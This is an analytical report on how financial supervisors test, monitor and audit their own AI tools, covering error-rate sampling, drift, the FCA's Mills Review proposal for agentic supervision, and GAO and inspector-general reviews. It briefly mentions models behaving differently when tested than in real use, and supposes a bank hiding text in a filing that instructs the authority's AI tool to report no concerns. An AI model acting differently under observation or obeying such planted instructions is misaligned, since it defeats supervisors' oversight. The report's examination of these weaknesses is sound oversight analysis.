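If the tool errs at a rate *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the experts find no errors in 300 outputs, the authority can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two errors raise it to about 2.1%.

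The formula holds only if the sample is random, which outputs chosen by analysts are not. It also requires the outputs to be independent. Summaries of 300 documents from ten banks may repeat the same few mistakes, and so provide less information than summaries of 300 documents from different banks. The bound also depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean outputs support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

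Rare errors are a bigger problem. The right-hand column below gives the chance that a sample shows no serious errors even though the tool makes one in every 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean sample at one error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 300 would contain no serious errors about three times in four. An authority that produces 20,000 summaries a year would still have about 20 with serious errors, and one of those might concern a bank that is about to run out of cash. A simple error rate also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a mistake about €3 billion of pledged bonds, so the authority has to count serious errors separately.

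Targeting the dangerous cases takes less work than thoroughly checking 3,000 outputs. Testers can insert a damaging remark in an annex of a real file and see whether the tool finds it. If it finds all of 300 planted remarks, the 1% bound applies to remarks of that kind, which is far more useful than a 1% bound on errors in general. But testers can only plant problems they have thought of, so these tests won't cover new kinds of fraud.

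### The trouble with past answers

A test records a miss or a false alarm when the tool disagrees with the experts' answer, but the experts may be wrong. If the analysts who originally rated a bank overlooked its pledged bonds, the test will penalize a tool that finds them and pass one that doesn't. An authority that trusts its old ratings may therefore choose the tool that best reproduces the analysts' errors.

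It helps to have two experts answer each case independently. If they disagree on 8% of the cases, the authority should not treat a 3% difference between two tools as meaningful until it has settled those cases. Experts who agree can still both miss the same thing, so later events, such as a failure or a restatement of accounts, are a valuable check when they exist. Past inspections are also biased, because the authority knows most about the firms it chose to inspect.

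Tests on past data can also mislead because a language model may already know what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when reading companies' earnings calls from 2019. Telling models to ignore later knowledge did not help, and models could work out masked company names and dates from small clues. In one study the survey covers, trading agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on a period after the model's training data ended.

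If a supervisor tests a model on a 2022 file about a bank that collapsed in 2023, the model may already have learned of the collapse in training. The file may be confidential, but the collapse was widely reported. A high score might then reflect the model's memory and be weak evidence of how it would assess a bank whose future is unknown. More recent cases avoid this problem, but their outcomes are often still unknown, so they are good for testing whether a tool reads documents correctly but much less useful for testing whether it predicts trouble.

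Breeden also raised a concern about evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. An authority can reduce this risk by mixing test files into ordinary work, so that nothing marks them as tests.

### Tiers, drift and new versions

No authority has the resources to run 3,000 checks on every tool, and most tools don't need them. The actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, noted in *It's Still Not Magic* (2026) that "mostly right" may be good enough for some financial tasks and dangerous for others. In late 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners that sorts banks' AI uses mainly by the potential consequences of failure. How much freedom the system has and how closely people oversee it also count, but technical sophistication does not. A crude program that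 can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes.

An authority that adopted the same approach might accept 60 clean outputs for a tool that translates news, but require 300, plus planted cases, for one that summarises liquidity files. For a tool that decides which firms staff will examine, it would also need to regularly inspect randomly chosen firms that the tool did not flag, since nothing else will reveal the firms it missed.

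A tool can pass these tests and get worse later, which is known as drift. A model trained on data from years of low interest rates may assess banks inaccurately when rates rise, and a tool that processed an old reporting template well may make errors on a new one. To detect drift, an authority can keep checking small random samples and watch for sudden changes in how many firms the tool flags. How often analysts overrule the tool is a less reliable signal. If the overrule rate drops from 10% to 2%, the tool may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking its output.

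Ren and colleagues point out that vendors also update the models they host, so the version a firm validated may not be the one it is running. Many authorities face this risk because they build on outside companies' models. An authority can ask for advance notice of updates in its contract, record which version produced each output, and rerun the whole test set before switching. Agents do not reliably repeat a decision even on identical inputs, so the authority should run each test case several times.

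Retesting a new version of the tool requires comparing results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old version failed on 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails on 12. The new version is better on average, but if seven of its 12 failures are cases that the old version handled well, analysts who have learned where to distrust the tool will now check the wrong cases.

Somebody has to order these tests and act on the results. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee or department, accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. An authority could ask itself the same question. The owner would set the threshold, keep the test results and decide when to suspend the tool. A different person should run the validation, because an owner who has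 spent two years building a tool is unlikely to test it as harshly as someone else would.

### What authorities ask of banks and publish about themselves

Authorities have long required similar testing from banks. From 2011, US supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7. According to Ren and colleagues, it called for staff independent of a model's developers to examine whether the design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its results with what happened.

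In April 2026 the US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with narrower guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, defended the change in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose, and said she expected banks to manage the newer systems through other risk-management practices. The American Banker piece accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies put nothing in their place.

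The OCC's framework, which covers generative and agentic AI, has since filled part of the gap. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls together make up one of its sixteen components; others include testing, performance monitoring, documentation and internal audit. Higher-consequence uses may warrant both more direct human oversight and more independent validation, so the OCC does not treat oversight and validation as substitutes. OCC examiners are to use the framework with judgement, and many of its controls are only illustrations.

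In the UK, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, introduced principles for managing model risk in 2023. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the principles apply to banks whatever technology they use, that they deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and that there were plans to refine them in 2026. Several firms at the Bank's roundtables praised the principles as pragmatic.

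| Rules or guidance for banks | Generative AI | What an authority could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | Not written for it | Independent testers and comparison with outcomes |
| US, revised guidance (April 2026) | Excluded | The same methods, for predictive models only |
| US, OCC framework (late 2026) | Covered | Sorting tools by the consequences of failure |
| UK principles (2023) | Covered, whatever the technology | One set of principles for old and new models |

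None of these documents binds the authorities' own tools, and the authorities talk about those tools differently in public. In Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, a speaker named Bullers described the Bank of England's approach as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with "a human somewhere in the loop". If a bank gave that answer, a supervisor would start by asking where the human is and how often the copilot is wrong. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare its framework and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text. Reviewing a single output in this way is probably sensible for a short document that many people will read closely.

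Machado's account of the ECB's tools and Amstad's of FINMA's also concern who decides and how staff trace a claim to its source. An outsider can't tell from either account how often the tools miss a risk. Amstad was describing a proof of concept, so FINMA may not have had a meaningful error rate yet, and any authority may have test results that it keeps private. Supervisors seem aware of the issue. At a Central Banking event in November 2026, they discussed how to combine agility with strong data and governance structures (*AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say*, Central Banking, 2026).

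Authorities have a fair reason to keep a tool's indicators and threshold secret, since a firm that knows exactly what triggers a flag can arrange its figures to avoid one. That reason doesn't justify withholding the tool's purpose, the size of the test, the rates of missed risks and false alarms, or the date of the last retest. An authority that expects banks to keep such records for its examiners could publish a page of them for each of its own important tools.

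### An average and the bank at hand

Those who want an analyst to check every material output reply, with good reason, that a tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the bank she is assessing. She can't detect that error from validation alone.

Suppose a tool omits an important fact in 1% of summaries. The rate could be 0.5% for the 95% of banks with ordinary balance sheets and 10.5% for the 5% with unusual ones. An analyst who relies on the published 1% for an unusual bank would underestimate the risk of an omission by a factor of ten. Testers can report separate rates for different kinds of bank, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable rates. If the test set contains only 12 unusual banks and the tool makes no mistakes on any of them, its true error rate for such banks could still be over 20%.

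An authority also cannot give a bank an error rate as its reason for a decision, because "our tool is right 99% of the time" contains no information about the bank's own lending or funding. In a related point about firms, *Andrew J Devin independent response* accepted that the FSB's draft covered the main risks, and asked whether the final version should also specify the evidential conditions that an AI-assisted decision has to meet.

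Supporters of system testing can accept this for formal decisions and still doubt that an analyst who rereads a summary will notice what is missing from it. Whether she will is an empirical question, but she could at least use the test results to decide where to look. If the tool does badly on annexes, or on banks that borrow against their bonds, she can go straight to those pages. If she finds the pledged bonds there, the tool's owner can add the file to the test set to check whether the next version finds them.

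## The view that AI agents can prepare supervisory work for human approval

An authority could also let AI agents prepare most of its supervisory work and ask people to approve the results. An agent might read a firm's submission, compare it with other evidence, identify missing information and draft a letter asking for it. An analyst would then approve, change or reject the letter. Supporters expect authorities to find problems sooner this way, because agents can watch thousands of firms at once.

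The most detailed proposal comes from the UK. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review, mostly concerns firms and their customers. Its sixth recommendation, made in July, is that the FCA consider building an "agentic supervisory model". The agents would help staff authorise firms, supervise them and take enforcement action, and would look for risks that spread across the market.

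### Five roles for a person

Mills measures an AI system's autonomy by what it leaves for a person to do. He names five roles for that person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For supervision, he groups the operator's and collaborator's tasks together.

| The person's role | What the AI does | Tasks in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Helps on request, or plans and acts together with the person | Searching, summarising, drafting and checking information |
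| Consultant | Leads the work and asks the person for guidance | Monitoring risk indicators, linking evidence within and across firms, proposing further enquiries |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Preparing information requests, supervisory actions or findings about a whole group of firms |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits while the person monitors | None, because Mills would not take the FCA this far |

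The "consultant" is the person, whom the agent consults when it reaches a point that needs judgement. Mills is not quite consistent about how much this person decides. In his summary the AI recommends and the human decides, while in his diagram the AI leads and the human gives guidance. An analyst who decides will pick which enquiry to pursue, but if she only gives guidance, the agent may pick, and she may never hear about the enquiries it rejected. The FCA would have to settle which role the analyst has before it built anything.

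Mills would develop the FCA's AI to the consultant and approver levels so that supervisors stay responsible for key decisions. An approver is a human in the loop, while an observer is on the loop. He sees deeper problems with accountability, auditing and redress at the observer level, because no person makes each decision. These problems would be serious for an authority, since a firm contesting a restriction on its business would find no official who had decided to impose it.

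The boundary is not entirely firm. Mills would also automate routine, lower-risk processes, and he keeps supervisors responsible for contact with firms except for "agent-to-agent communication". If an FCA agent can question a bank's agent without anyone's approval, the FCA is already close to the observer level for that exchange.

### What the FCA has decided

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists all seven of its recommendations as matters "for the FCA Board to consider", and Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) confirms that the Board decides which to adopt and when. By early December 2026, the Board did not appear to have announced a formal decision on the sixth recommendation.

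The FCA's leaders are nonetheless moving in the same direction. Before the Review, the FCA had announced it was building an AI tool to speed up authorisations, with its people "at the heart of decision-making". In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke of exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). When the Review came out, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said the recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing, including its own use of AI (International Adviser, *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase of AI-driven*). By October the FCA was planning to become an "agentic regulator" that would automate more of its supervisory work and intervene faster (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*).

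Rathi was more specific and more cautious in a draft speech for 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), he suggested that agents could review cases, bring together returns and intelligence, and flag gaps for staff. He left judgements about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system to human specialists, and gave no timetable. An agent that flags gaps works at about the consultant level. Rathi's examples don't include agents that prepare supervisory actions for approval, so the FCA may be some way from adopting that part of the proposal.

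### Risks that no single firm can see

The best argument for using agents is that some risks can be seen only by looking across many firms. Mills gives the example of a widely used AI model whose behaviour changes after an update. Each firm notices only a signal too weak to act on, and the change may have harmed many customers by the time anyone sees the pattern.

In a hypothetical case, 60 lenders use the same outside model to judge whether borrowers can afford a loan, and each normally receives 20 complaints a month. After the developer updates the model, complaints rise by 15%, to 23 at each lender. If complaints arrive independently, a lender's monthly count typically varies by about √20, or 4.5, by chance, so three extra complaints are too few to stand out. Across the 60 lenders, however, complaints rise from 1,200 to 1,380. That total typically varies by about √1,200, or 35, by chance.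 The rise of 180 is more than five times as large, so it almost certainly has a real cause.

Ordinary software can add up complaints if somebody already knows that these 60 lenders share a model. Agents could discover the shared model by reading contracts, outsourcing records and the complaints themselves. Mills wants similar tools to search trading data for market abuse, compare prices and customer outcomes across firms, and scan promotions for new kinds of fraud. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, also wants regulators to pay more attention to system-wide risks.

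This searching also makes it harder for the approver to tell real patterns from chance. If an agent tests 10,000 ways of grouping firms and reports every rise of more than three times the usual variation, chance alone will produce about 13 such rises. An analyst who sees one of them, neatly written up with a chart, can't tell whether it is real unless she knows how many groupings the agent tried. A second month of data would help, since a chance pattern will usually disappear, but waiting for it would lose some of the speed that the authority wanted from agents.

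Near-real-time monitoring also needs timely, structured data from firms. Mills expects larger firms to manage this sooner and smaller ones to need simpler systems or more time. In the early years, monitoring might therefore cover large firms well but miss a problem that mostly affected small ones. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks unless the FCA adjusts its thresholds for what counts as material.

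There are still good reasons to try agents, because they can work faster and cover more material than analysts. No team of analysts could read everything firms send, and much of it gets little attention. Slaughter and May suggested that the most pressing question may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace with the technology. An authority that relies on periodic returns and manual reading will probably find many problems that span several firms late.

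### Two minutes an item

Whether approval remains a real check depends partly on how much there is to approve. Suppose agents send an analyst 200 items a day and she spends two minutes on each. That takes 6 hours 40 minutes, which leaves 50 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day for meetings, calls to firms and other work. In two minutes she can read a short draft and notice a wrong name or an odd tone, but she can't check an audit report for pledged bonds.

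| Time spent on each item | Total for 200 items | Analysts needed, each reviewing for 6 hours 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 100 hours | 15 |

An authority wouldn't treat every item alike. The analyst could spend 15 minutes on each of the 20 most important items, which takes five hours. If her total review time stays the same, that leaves 100 minutes for the other 180, or 33 seconds each. That may be enough if those items are reminders about late returns. But in a system built to save time, the agent will probably choose which 20 items get the longer review.

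Small error rates add up at this volume. If 1% of the items contain a serious mistake, the analyst receives two a day. If she catches half of them, she misses one every working day, or roughly 220 a year. Reducing the agent's error rate to 0.1% would lower this to 22, provided she stays equally alert. That is doubtful, because she would then see a serious mistake only once a week.

Mills warns that oversight in firms can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. He also wants the FCA's own AI to meet the standards it expects of firms, so the warning applies to his sixth recommendation as well. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people who make the final decision will at some point stop judging independently and "just rubber-stamp" the AI's suggestions. They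 were also writing about regulated firms, which they expect to counter the risk through training and organisational processes.

Training does not give analysts more time for review. An authority can limit the number of items to what its analysts can properly check and make the agents wait when the queue is full. It can also log how long each approval took, since an approval after ten seconds otherwise looks the same in the file as one after ten minutes. Mills gives no figures for the approvals his model would generate or the staff it would need, so it is unclear whether the FCA's approvers could check the work properly or would fall behind.

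### Approving an action, verifying an assessment

Even an analyst with plenty of time may fail to verify the assessment that led an agent to prepare an action. The analyst may naturally check whether the action is sensible instead of whether the assessment is true.

Suppose an agent concludes that a payment firm held too little of its customers' money on two days in March, and drafts a request for that month's records. The request is lawful, polite and easy to answer, so an analyst approves it. But there was no shortfall. The agent had matched the firm's returns with the bank statements of another company with almost the same name. It also did not mention that the firm keeps all its customers' money at one weak bank.

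For an information request, an analyst may only need to approve the action, without going back to the evidence. A mistaken request takes up a few hours of the firm's time, and the firm's reply will probably expose the error. But a mistaken order to stop taking new customers can ruin a firm before anyone corrects it. Mills advises firms to decide where they need human approval based on the risk of the activity and whether they can reverse the action. An authority could use the same rule to decide when an analyst must go back to the evidence.

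Minor actions also need some care, because they stay in the firm's file. Four mistaken requests about customers' money make a firm look as if it has a persistent problem. An agent that later reads the file may raise the firm's risk score, and an analyst may agree, even though all four requests came from the same mismatched statements.

The analyst needs to see the agent's steps as well as its result to verify an assessment. The agent's explanation may not be true, as Reed and colleagues point out, so an automatic log is better evidence. If the log shows which documents the agent opened, which records it matched and which searches found nothing, the analyst can see that the bank statements belong to another company. Mills lists audit and escalation protocols among the investments his model requires. However, the log must be short enough to use, because an analyst with two minutes to check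 an assessment won't read 300 steps.

### Cases the agent never escalates

In Mills's model, agents would triage firms' submissions by urgency, monitor firms continuously and escalate outliers to supervisors. He places this monitoring at the approver level, but a person has nothing to approve when the agent does not escalate a submission. In those cases the person is at most an observer and usually never sees the submission.

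Suppose an authority receives 10,000 submissions a month, of which 100 contain signs of a serious problem. The agent escalates 400 submissions, including 80 of those 100. Analysts check all 400 and make no mistakes. Their records will show that human review worked perfectly, even though no one looked at the other 20 submissions with signs of a serious problem.

An agent that misses 20 of the 100 problems can still be a large improvement on current practice. Without it, the same analysts might have had time to read 400 submissions. They would find about four of the problems if they chose submissions at random, and might find 40 if experience led them to the right firms.

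The improvement depends on analysts not assuming that a submission is sound because the agent flagged nothing. Before the authority used agents, it was clear when nobody had read a submission, but now the file may carry a note that it was "reviewed", which may reassure the next analyst. An authority could avoid this by recording that an agent processed the submission and that no person read it.

Analysts could also read a random sample of the submissions the agent did not escalate. In this example, 20 problems remain among 9,600 submissions, so a sample of 200 has only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. If the authority draws a fresh sample every month, the chance of finding at least one within six months rises to about 92%. Analysts would find more by also reading the cases the agent nearly escalated and following up complaints about firms it rated safe.

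Workload and triage affect each other. If analysts can handle only 200 cases a month, the authority will be tempted to raise the threshold until the agent sends only 200. The agent might then catch 60 of the 100 problems instead of 80, so the staffing limit would have caused 20 more misses without anyone deciding to accept them.

### AI assessing AI

A supervisor who checks an agent's work against a firm's submission assumes that the submission describes the firm accurately, which is becoming less certain. In his Lisbon speech, Machado observed that banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to the ECB, and that supervisors increasingly use AI to review it. He warned that AI could end up assessing AI while the underlying risks stay hidden.

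This can happen without dishonesty. In the case of the pledged bonds, suppose the bank asks a language model to turn its internal notes into a report on liquidity. The model reduces the auditor's remark about €3 billion of bonds to a sentence saying the bank "continues to optimise its use of collateral". The authority's tool then summarises the report and grades collateral management as adequate. An analyst checks the summary against the report and finds that they match. She has done the check correctly, but she learns nothing about the bonds because the bank's report doesn't mention them.

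AI drafting also removes a clue that analysts have relied on. A confused recovery plan often comes from a bank with confused planning. Once a language model can produce a clear and complete plan for any bank, analysts can learn little about a bank from how well its plan is written. A bank can also revise its draft until a model similar to the authority's flags no problems. A dishonest bank might even hide text in the document that instructs the authority's tool to report no concerns.

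As countermeasures, Machado proposed that supervisors check samples of a bank's raw data, compare what the bank says with indicators from other sources, and be suspicious when everything seems "too neat".

Sampling raw data would work well for the bonds. The analyst asks for the full list, picks 20 at random and requests the records showing who has a claim on each. If 30% of the bonds on the list are pledged, the chance that all 20 are unpledged is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. She needs the underlying records because another table prepared by the bank might repeat the original mistake. The method is weaker for problems that have no obvious list to sample, such as a board that never challenges its chief executive.

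She could reconcile the narrative with independent indicators by comparing the bank's account with records held by the lenders that took the bonds as collateral, or by checking whether the bank has started paying more to borrow. An indicator is independent only if it comes from a different source than the narrative. The bank's return and its written report would agree here because both treat the bonds as unpledged.

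Questioning reports that look too neat takes the least work but gives the least certain result. A report that finds every risk under control in a year when the bank replaced its main IT system should be checked further, and so should near-identical paragraphs from five different banks. But an honest bank with a good drafting tool will also produce a neat report, so neatness is a reason to sample the data, but an authority could not fairly mark a bank down for it.

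Machado called these measures practical, and they are, but they take time and require the bank's cooperation. They also conflict with part of Mills's plan, because he hopes continuous data flows will spare firms many one-off requests, and sampling raw data often requires one. An authority that adopts agents would need to keep making some of those requests, and to make them unpredictable enough that firms can't prepare.

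The problem would be greater if firms' agents answered the authority's agents directly. Mills considers such exchanges but leaves open whether they need machine-readable data throughout or whether the FCA should introduce them case by case. Structured data would leave less room for vague phrases like "optimise its use of collateral". But it would not have prevented the original error, because the bank entered the pledged bonds as free in a structured return. Proceeding case by case would give analysts a chance to check some answers against the underlying records before the authority relied on the rest.

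### A second model as checker

An authority short of analysts may use a second AI model to check the first, as FINMA plans to do with its inspection tool. The second model can read every output and doesn't get tired, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the first model omits an important fact from 50 of 1,000 summaries, and the checker catches 80% of omissions in tests. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the first model's errors, it will catch 40 omissions and leave ten. But if 30 of the omissions occur because both models process scanned annexes poorly, the checker will miss those 30 and catch 16 of the other 20, leaving 34. The authority may believe that it has removed 80% of the omissions when it has removed only 32%.

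Models from different developers may share fewer weaknesses, but they are trained on much of the same public text and can fail on the same poor scan. Changing the task can help more. The authority can give the checker only the source documents and ask for every fact that would worsen the bank's liquidity, rather than asking whether a summary is accurate, so that a fluent summary can't sway it. A program or an analyst then compares this list with the first model's. To measure the real catch rate, the authority should test the checker on the first model's own mistakes.

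When two models disagree, an analyst has good reason to review the file. Agreement is a much weaker reason to skip the review, because both models can make the same error. An authority that sends its analysts only the disagreements will miss every error the models share.

Language models also tend to favour their own output when they evaluate written work. This bias may be stronger or weaker in supervisory tasks, but if it carries over, a model will be too lenient when it checks its own draft and may recommend that draft over an analyst's corrected version. An authority should therefore not let a model overrule an analyst's correction to that model's own work.

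## The view that auditors outside the supervisory team must check too

People also tend to judge their own work leniently. The team that builds an AI tool wants it to succeed, and the analysts who use it want to keep the time it saves them. Supporters of outside checking conclude that neither group should be the tool's only judge. They still want analysts to verify outputs and the supervisory authority to validate its tools, but they also want someone with no stake in the result to repeat part of that work.

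A team can overrate its tool without being dishonest. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the instructions for a summarising tool and tests each on the same 200 files. Every version has a true failure rate of 10%, so a typical one fails on about 20 files. If the versions fail on unrelated files, the best of the 20 will typically fail on only 12 or 13 by chance. The team picks that version and reports a failure rate of about 6%. An outsider who runs it on 200 new files should expect about 20 failures. Someone reading the team's report would struggle to spot the problem, because it probably won't mention the 19 rejected versions.

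### Four kinds of outside checker

How much a checker can see depends on how far outside the team the checker stands.

| Checker | What it can see | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation unit (the authority's own staff, but not those who built the tool) | The tool's settings, the test files and confidential bank data, before launch | Mistakes the whole authority shares, such as past ratings that were wrong |
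| Internal audit (staff who report to the authority's board or audit committee) | Logs, approvals and test records, and so whether people followed the controls | Errors that slip through even when everyone follows the controls |
| Public auditor or inspector general | Records across departments, and sometimes across several authorities | Recent changes, because audits are slow |
| Another authority or a researcher testing the same tool | How the tool performs on different files, with different experts judging it | How this authority's analysts use it |

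The FCA has something like the first arrangement. Its ethics framework requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment, according to Resch in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*. It matters a lot who does the evaluating, because a unit that reports to the head of the AI programme will find it harder to block a launch than one that reports to the board.

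Internal auditors can redo some of the team's checks. Suppose the team checked 300 summaries and found errors in three. An auditor rechecks 100 of the 297 that passed and finds errors in four. This suggests that the team missed about 12 in total, and that the error rate is closer to 5% than 1%. Because the estimate is based on only four faulty summaries, the team could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 5 to about 25, but those four are enough to show that 1% is too low.

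Comparing results with other authorities can help locate a fault. If ten authorities build tools on the same model, run them on the same 50 test files and find that all ten tools miss the same remark, the weakness probably lies in the model. If only one tool misses it, that authority should look first at its own retrieval layer or instructions. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) describes how national auditors in several countries compared their countries' readiness for AI using a shared set of nine topics and more than 92 questions. The audit did not cover supervisors' tools, but authorities could compare those in much the same way.

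### The GAO review of seven US regulators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI in finance from November 2023 to May 2025. Part of its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers the AI tools used by seven regulators: the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auditors read the regulators' policies, strategies and inventories of AI uses, and interviewed officials from all seven.

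Of the seven agencies, the Federal Reserve and the SEC used AI for the most activities as of December 2024. Federal Reserve examiners used it to search the documents they collect about a bank, which usually number between 100 and more than 1,000. They had previously reviewed these by hand. The SEC used AI to look for insider trading, and specialists reviewed the trades it flagged. The NCUA used AI in stress tests. It also predicted the figures in credit unions' quarterly reports and queried those outside the predicted range. None of the seven used generative AI for supervision or market oversight, though some were exploring it.

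Most of the regulators told GAO that AI outputs inform staff decisions but are not the sole source for them. This is only partly reassuring, because the evidence is largely officials' statements and agency documents, which don't measure how heavily staff rely on the outputs. An examiner who gives an AI prediction 95% of the weight and glances at one other document is not using it as a sole source, and neither is one who reads six documents, all picked by the search tool.

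GAO used a more exacting method to assess the guidance that regulators give banks. It turned the 72 subcategories of good practice in a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework into yes-or-no questions. One analyst scored the guidance, and a second reviewed the scores independently. GAO did not report a similar exercise for the regulators' own tools. GAO's only recommendation to an agency was that the NCUA improve its guidance on the models that credit unions use, and GAO still lists it as open.

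Auditors could test the tools themselves with simple checks. For the Federal Reserve's search tool, they could take 50 past examinations that uncovered a serious problem and see whether a search brings up the document that revealed it. They could also check the logs to see how often examiners open documents that the tool did not return. For the NCUA's reports, they could alter some correct figures and count how many the tool flags. If the tool's expected range for loan losses is $1.5 million to $4.5 million, a credit union that lost $4 million could report $2 million without the tool flagging it.

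Such a review is partly out of date by the time it appears. In Central Banking's benchmark, AI use roughly tripled in a year, and vendors keep updating their models. A public auditor is therefore better able to check whether an authority retests each new version than to test every version itself.

### What inspectors general have looked at

In the United States, inspectors general work closer to the tools. Each audits a particular agency from an office attached to it but independent of its management. Eight of those with financial responsibilities share information through a council. CIGFO (2026), the council's annual report, notes that the regulators' joint stability body now has using AI to promote financial stability among its priorities.

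Inspectors general also list AI among their concerns. Federal Reserve OIG's *Major Management Challenges* (2025) includes making use of AI, and FDIC OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) places AI implementation under cyber and data security. Their recent audits have mostly concerned other subjects. FDIC OIG's three audit and review reports from October 2025 to March 2026 covered a student residence, an IT contract and a failed bank. In early December 2026, Federal Reserve OIG's *Ongoing Work* listed 18 reviews. None names AI as its subject, though the one on IT investments could include it. In an audit of how the SEC reviews companies' disclosures, SEC OIG (2025) encouraged managers to keep looking for steps to automate but made no formal recommendation.

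In 2025, the Swiss Federal Audit Office published an audit of the use of AI in supervision, covering FINMA. Outside finance, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs studied the AI chat tools that the department gave its clinical staff. FedScoop reported that the inspector general found the department lacked proper governance for the tools and had limited ability to monitor their errors. A financial authority whose analysts summarise bank files with a general-purpose chatbot could easily have the same problems.

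The IT contract audit shows how an inspector general might test an AI tool. The FDIC had a $300 million agreement with a contractor to run its IT infrastructure. FDIC OIG looked for the data behind the contractor's performance figures and found that the FDIC had not always made the contractor hand over that data. The OIG also questioned $4.6 million of charges because the FDIC had not kept the supporting data. If a vendor promises 98% accurate summaries, auditors could similarly ask which files it used to measure accuracy and whether anyone at the authority checked the result.

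Reviews of failed banks offer rarer evidence because they compare supervisors' judgments with what happened. If an FDIC-supervised bank fails and costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the FDIC's inspector general to review the failure. Smaller failures can also get an in-depth review. Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago failed in January 2025 after at least $20.7 million of deposits turned out to be missing from its main accounting system, and the reviewers re-examined weaknesses that examiners had noted since 2017. A future review could also reconstruct each AI tool's outputs about the bank and how analysts responded to them, but only if the authority had kept the outputs. Such a review could not detect false alarms at banks that survived.

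Auditors can recommend changes but usually can't impose them. At the end of March 2026, 16 of FDIC OIG's recommendations had been open for more than a year.

### Inventories and the missing audits

Auditors must know that a tool exists before they can audit it. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* says that the Board will report its practices for each use in an annual inventory. In October 2026, the Board renamed this the "SI use case inventory", after an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

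These lists give an outsider a starting point, but they have gaps. The OCC had not published its inventory when GAO finished its work, so the auditors relied on what OCC officials told them. An inventory also won't include a public chatbot that an analyst uses without telling anyone. An agency could also list each tool's latest test results in its inventory.

Regular audits seem to be rare worldwide, judging by figures in *SupTech, Culture & Ethics* (Resch, 2026). The figures come from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which surveyed 148 authorities in 105 countries.

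| Practice | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Formal ethical framework for AI or advanced analytics | 26.1% |
| Mandatory training on ethical AI for the people who build and use tools | 12% |
| Regular audits or reviews of AI systems for ethical compliance | 6% |
| Published transparency reports on AI use | 5% |

If all 148 authorities answered, 6% is about nine of them. The figure counts those that hold ethics reviews, which may or may not test for bias. An authority that measured its tools' errors every month but held no ethics reviews would not be counted.

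Only 8.1% of authorities named bias or discrimination as a barrier to using AI. Resch suspects this is because so few look for it. That is plausible, although some authorities may use AI for tasks such as document search, where discrimination is a smaller worry. Bias can still affect firms. If inspectors have visited small lenders more often than large ones, their files contain more findings about small lenders, and a model trained on those files may flag small lenders too readily. The team that chose the files may not see this as bias, because the model's results match the authority's experience.

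### Confidential files and scarce expertise

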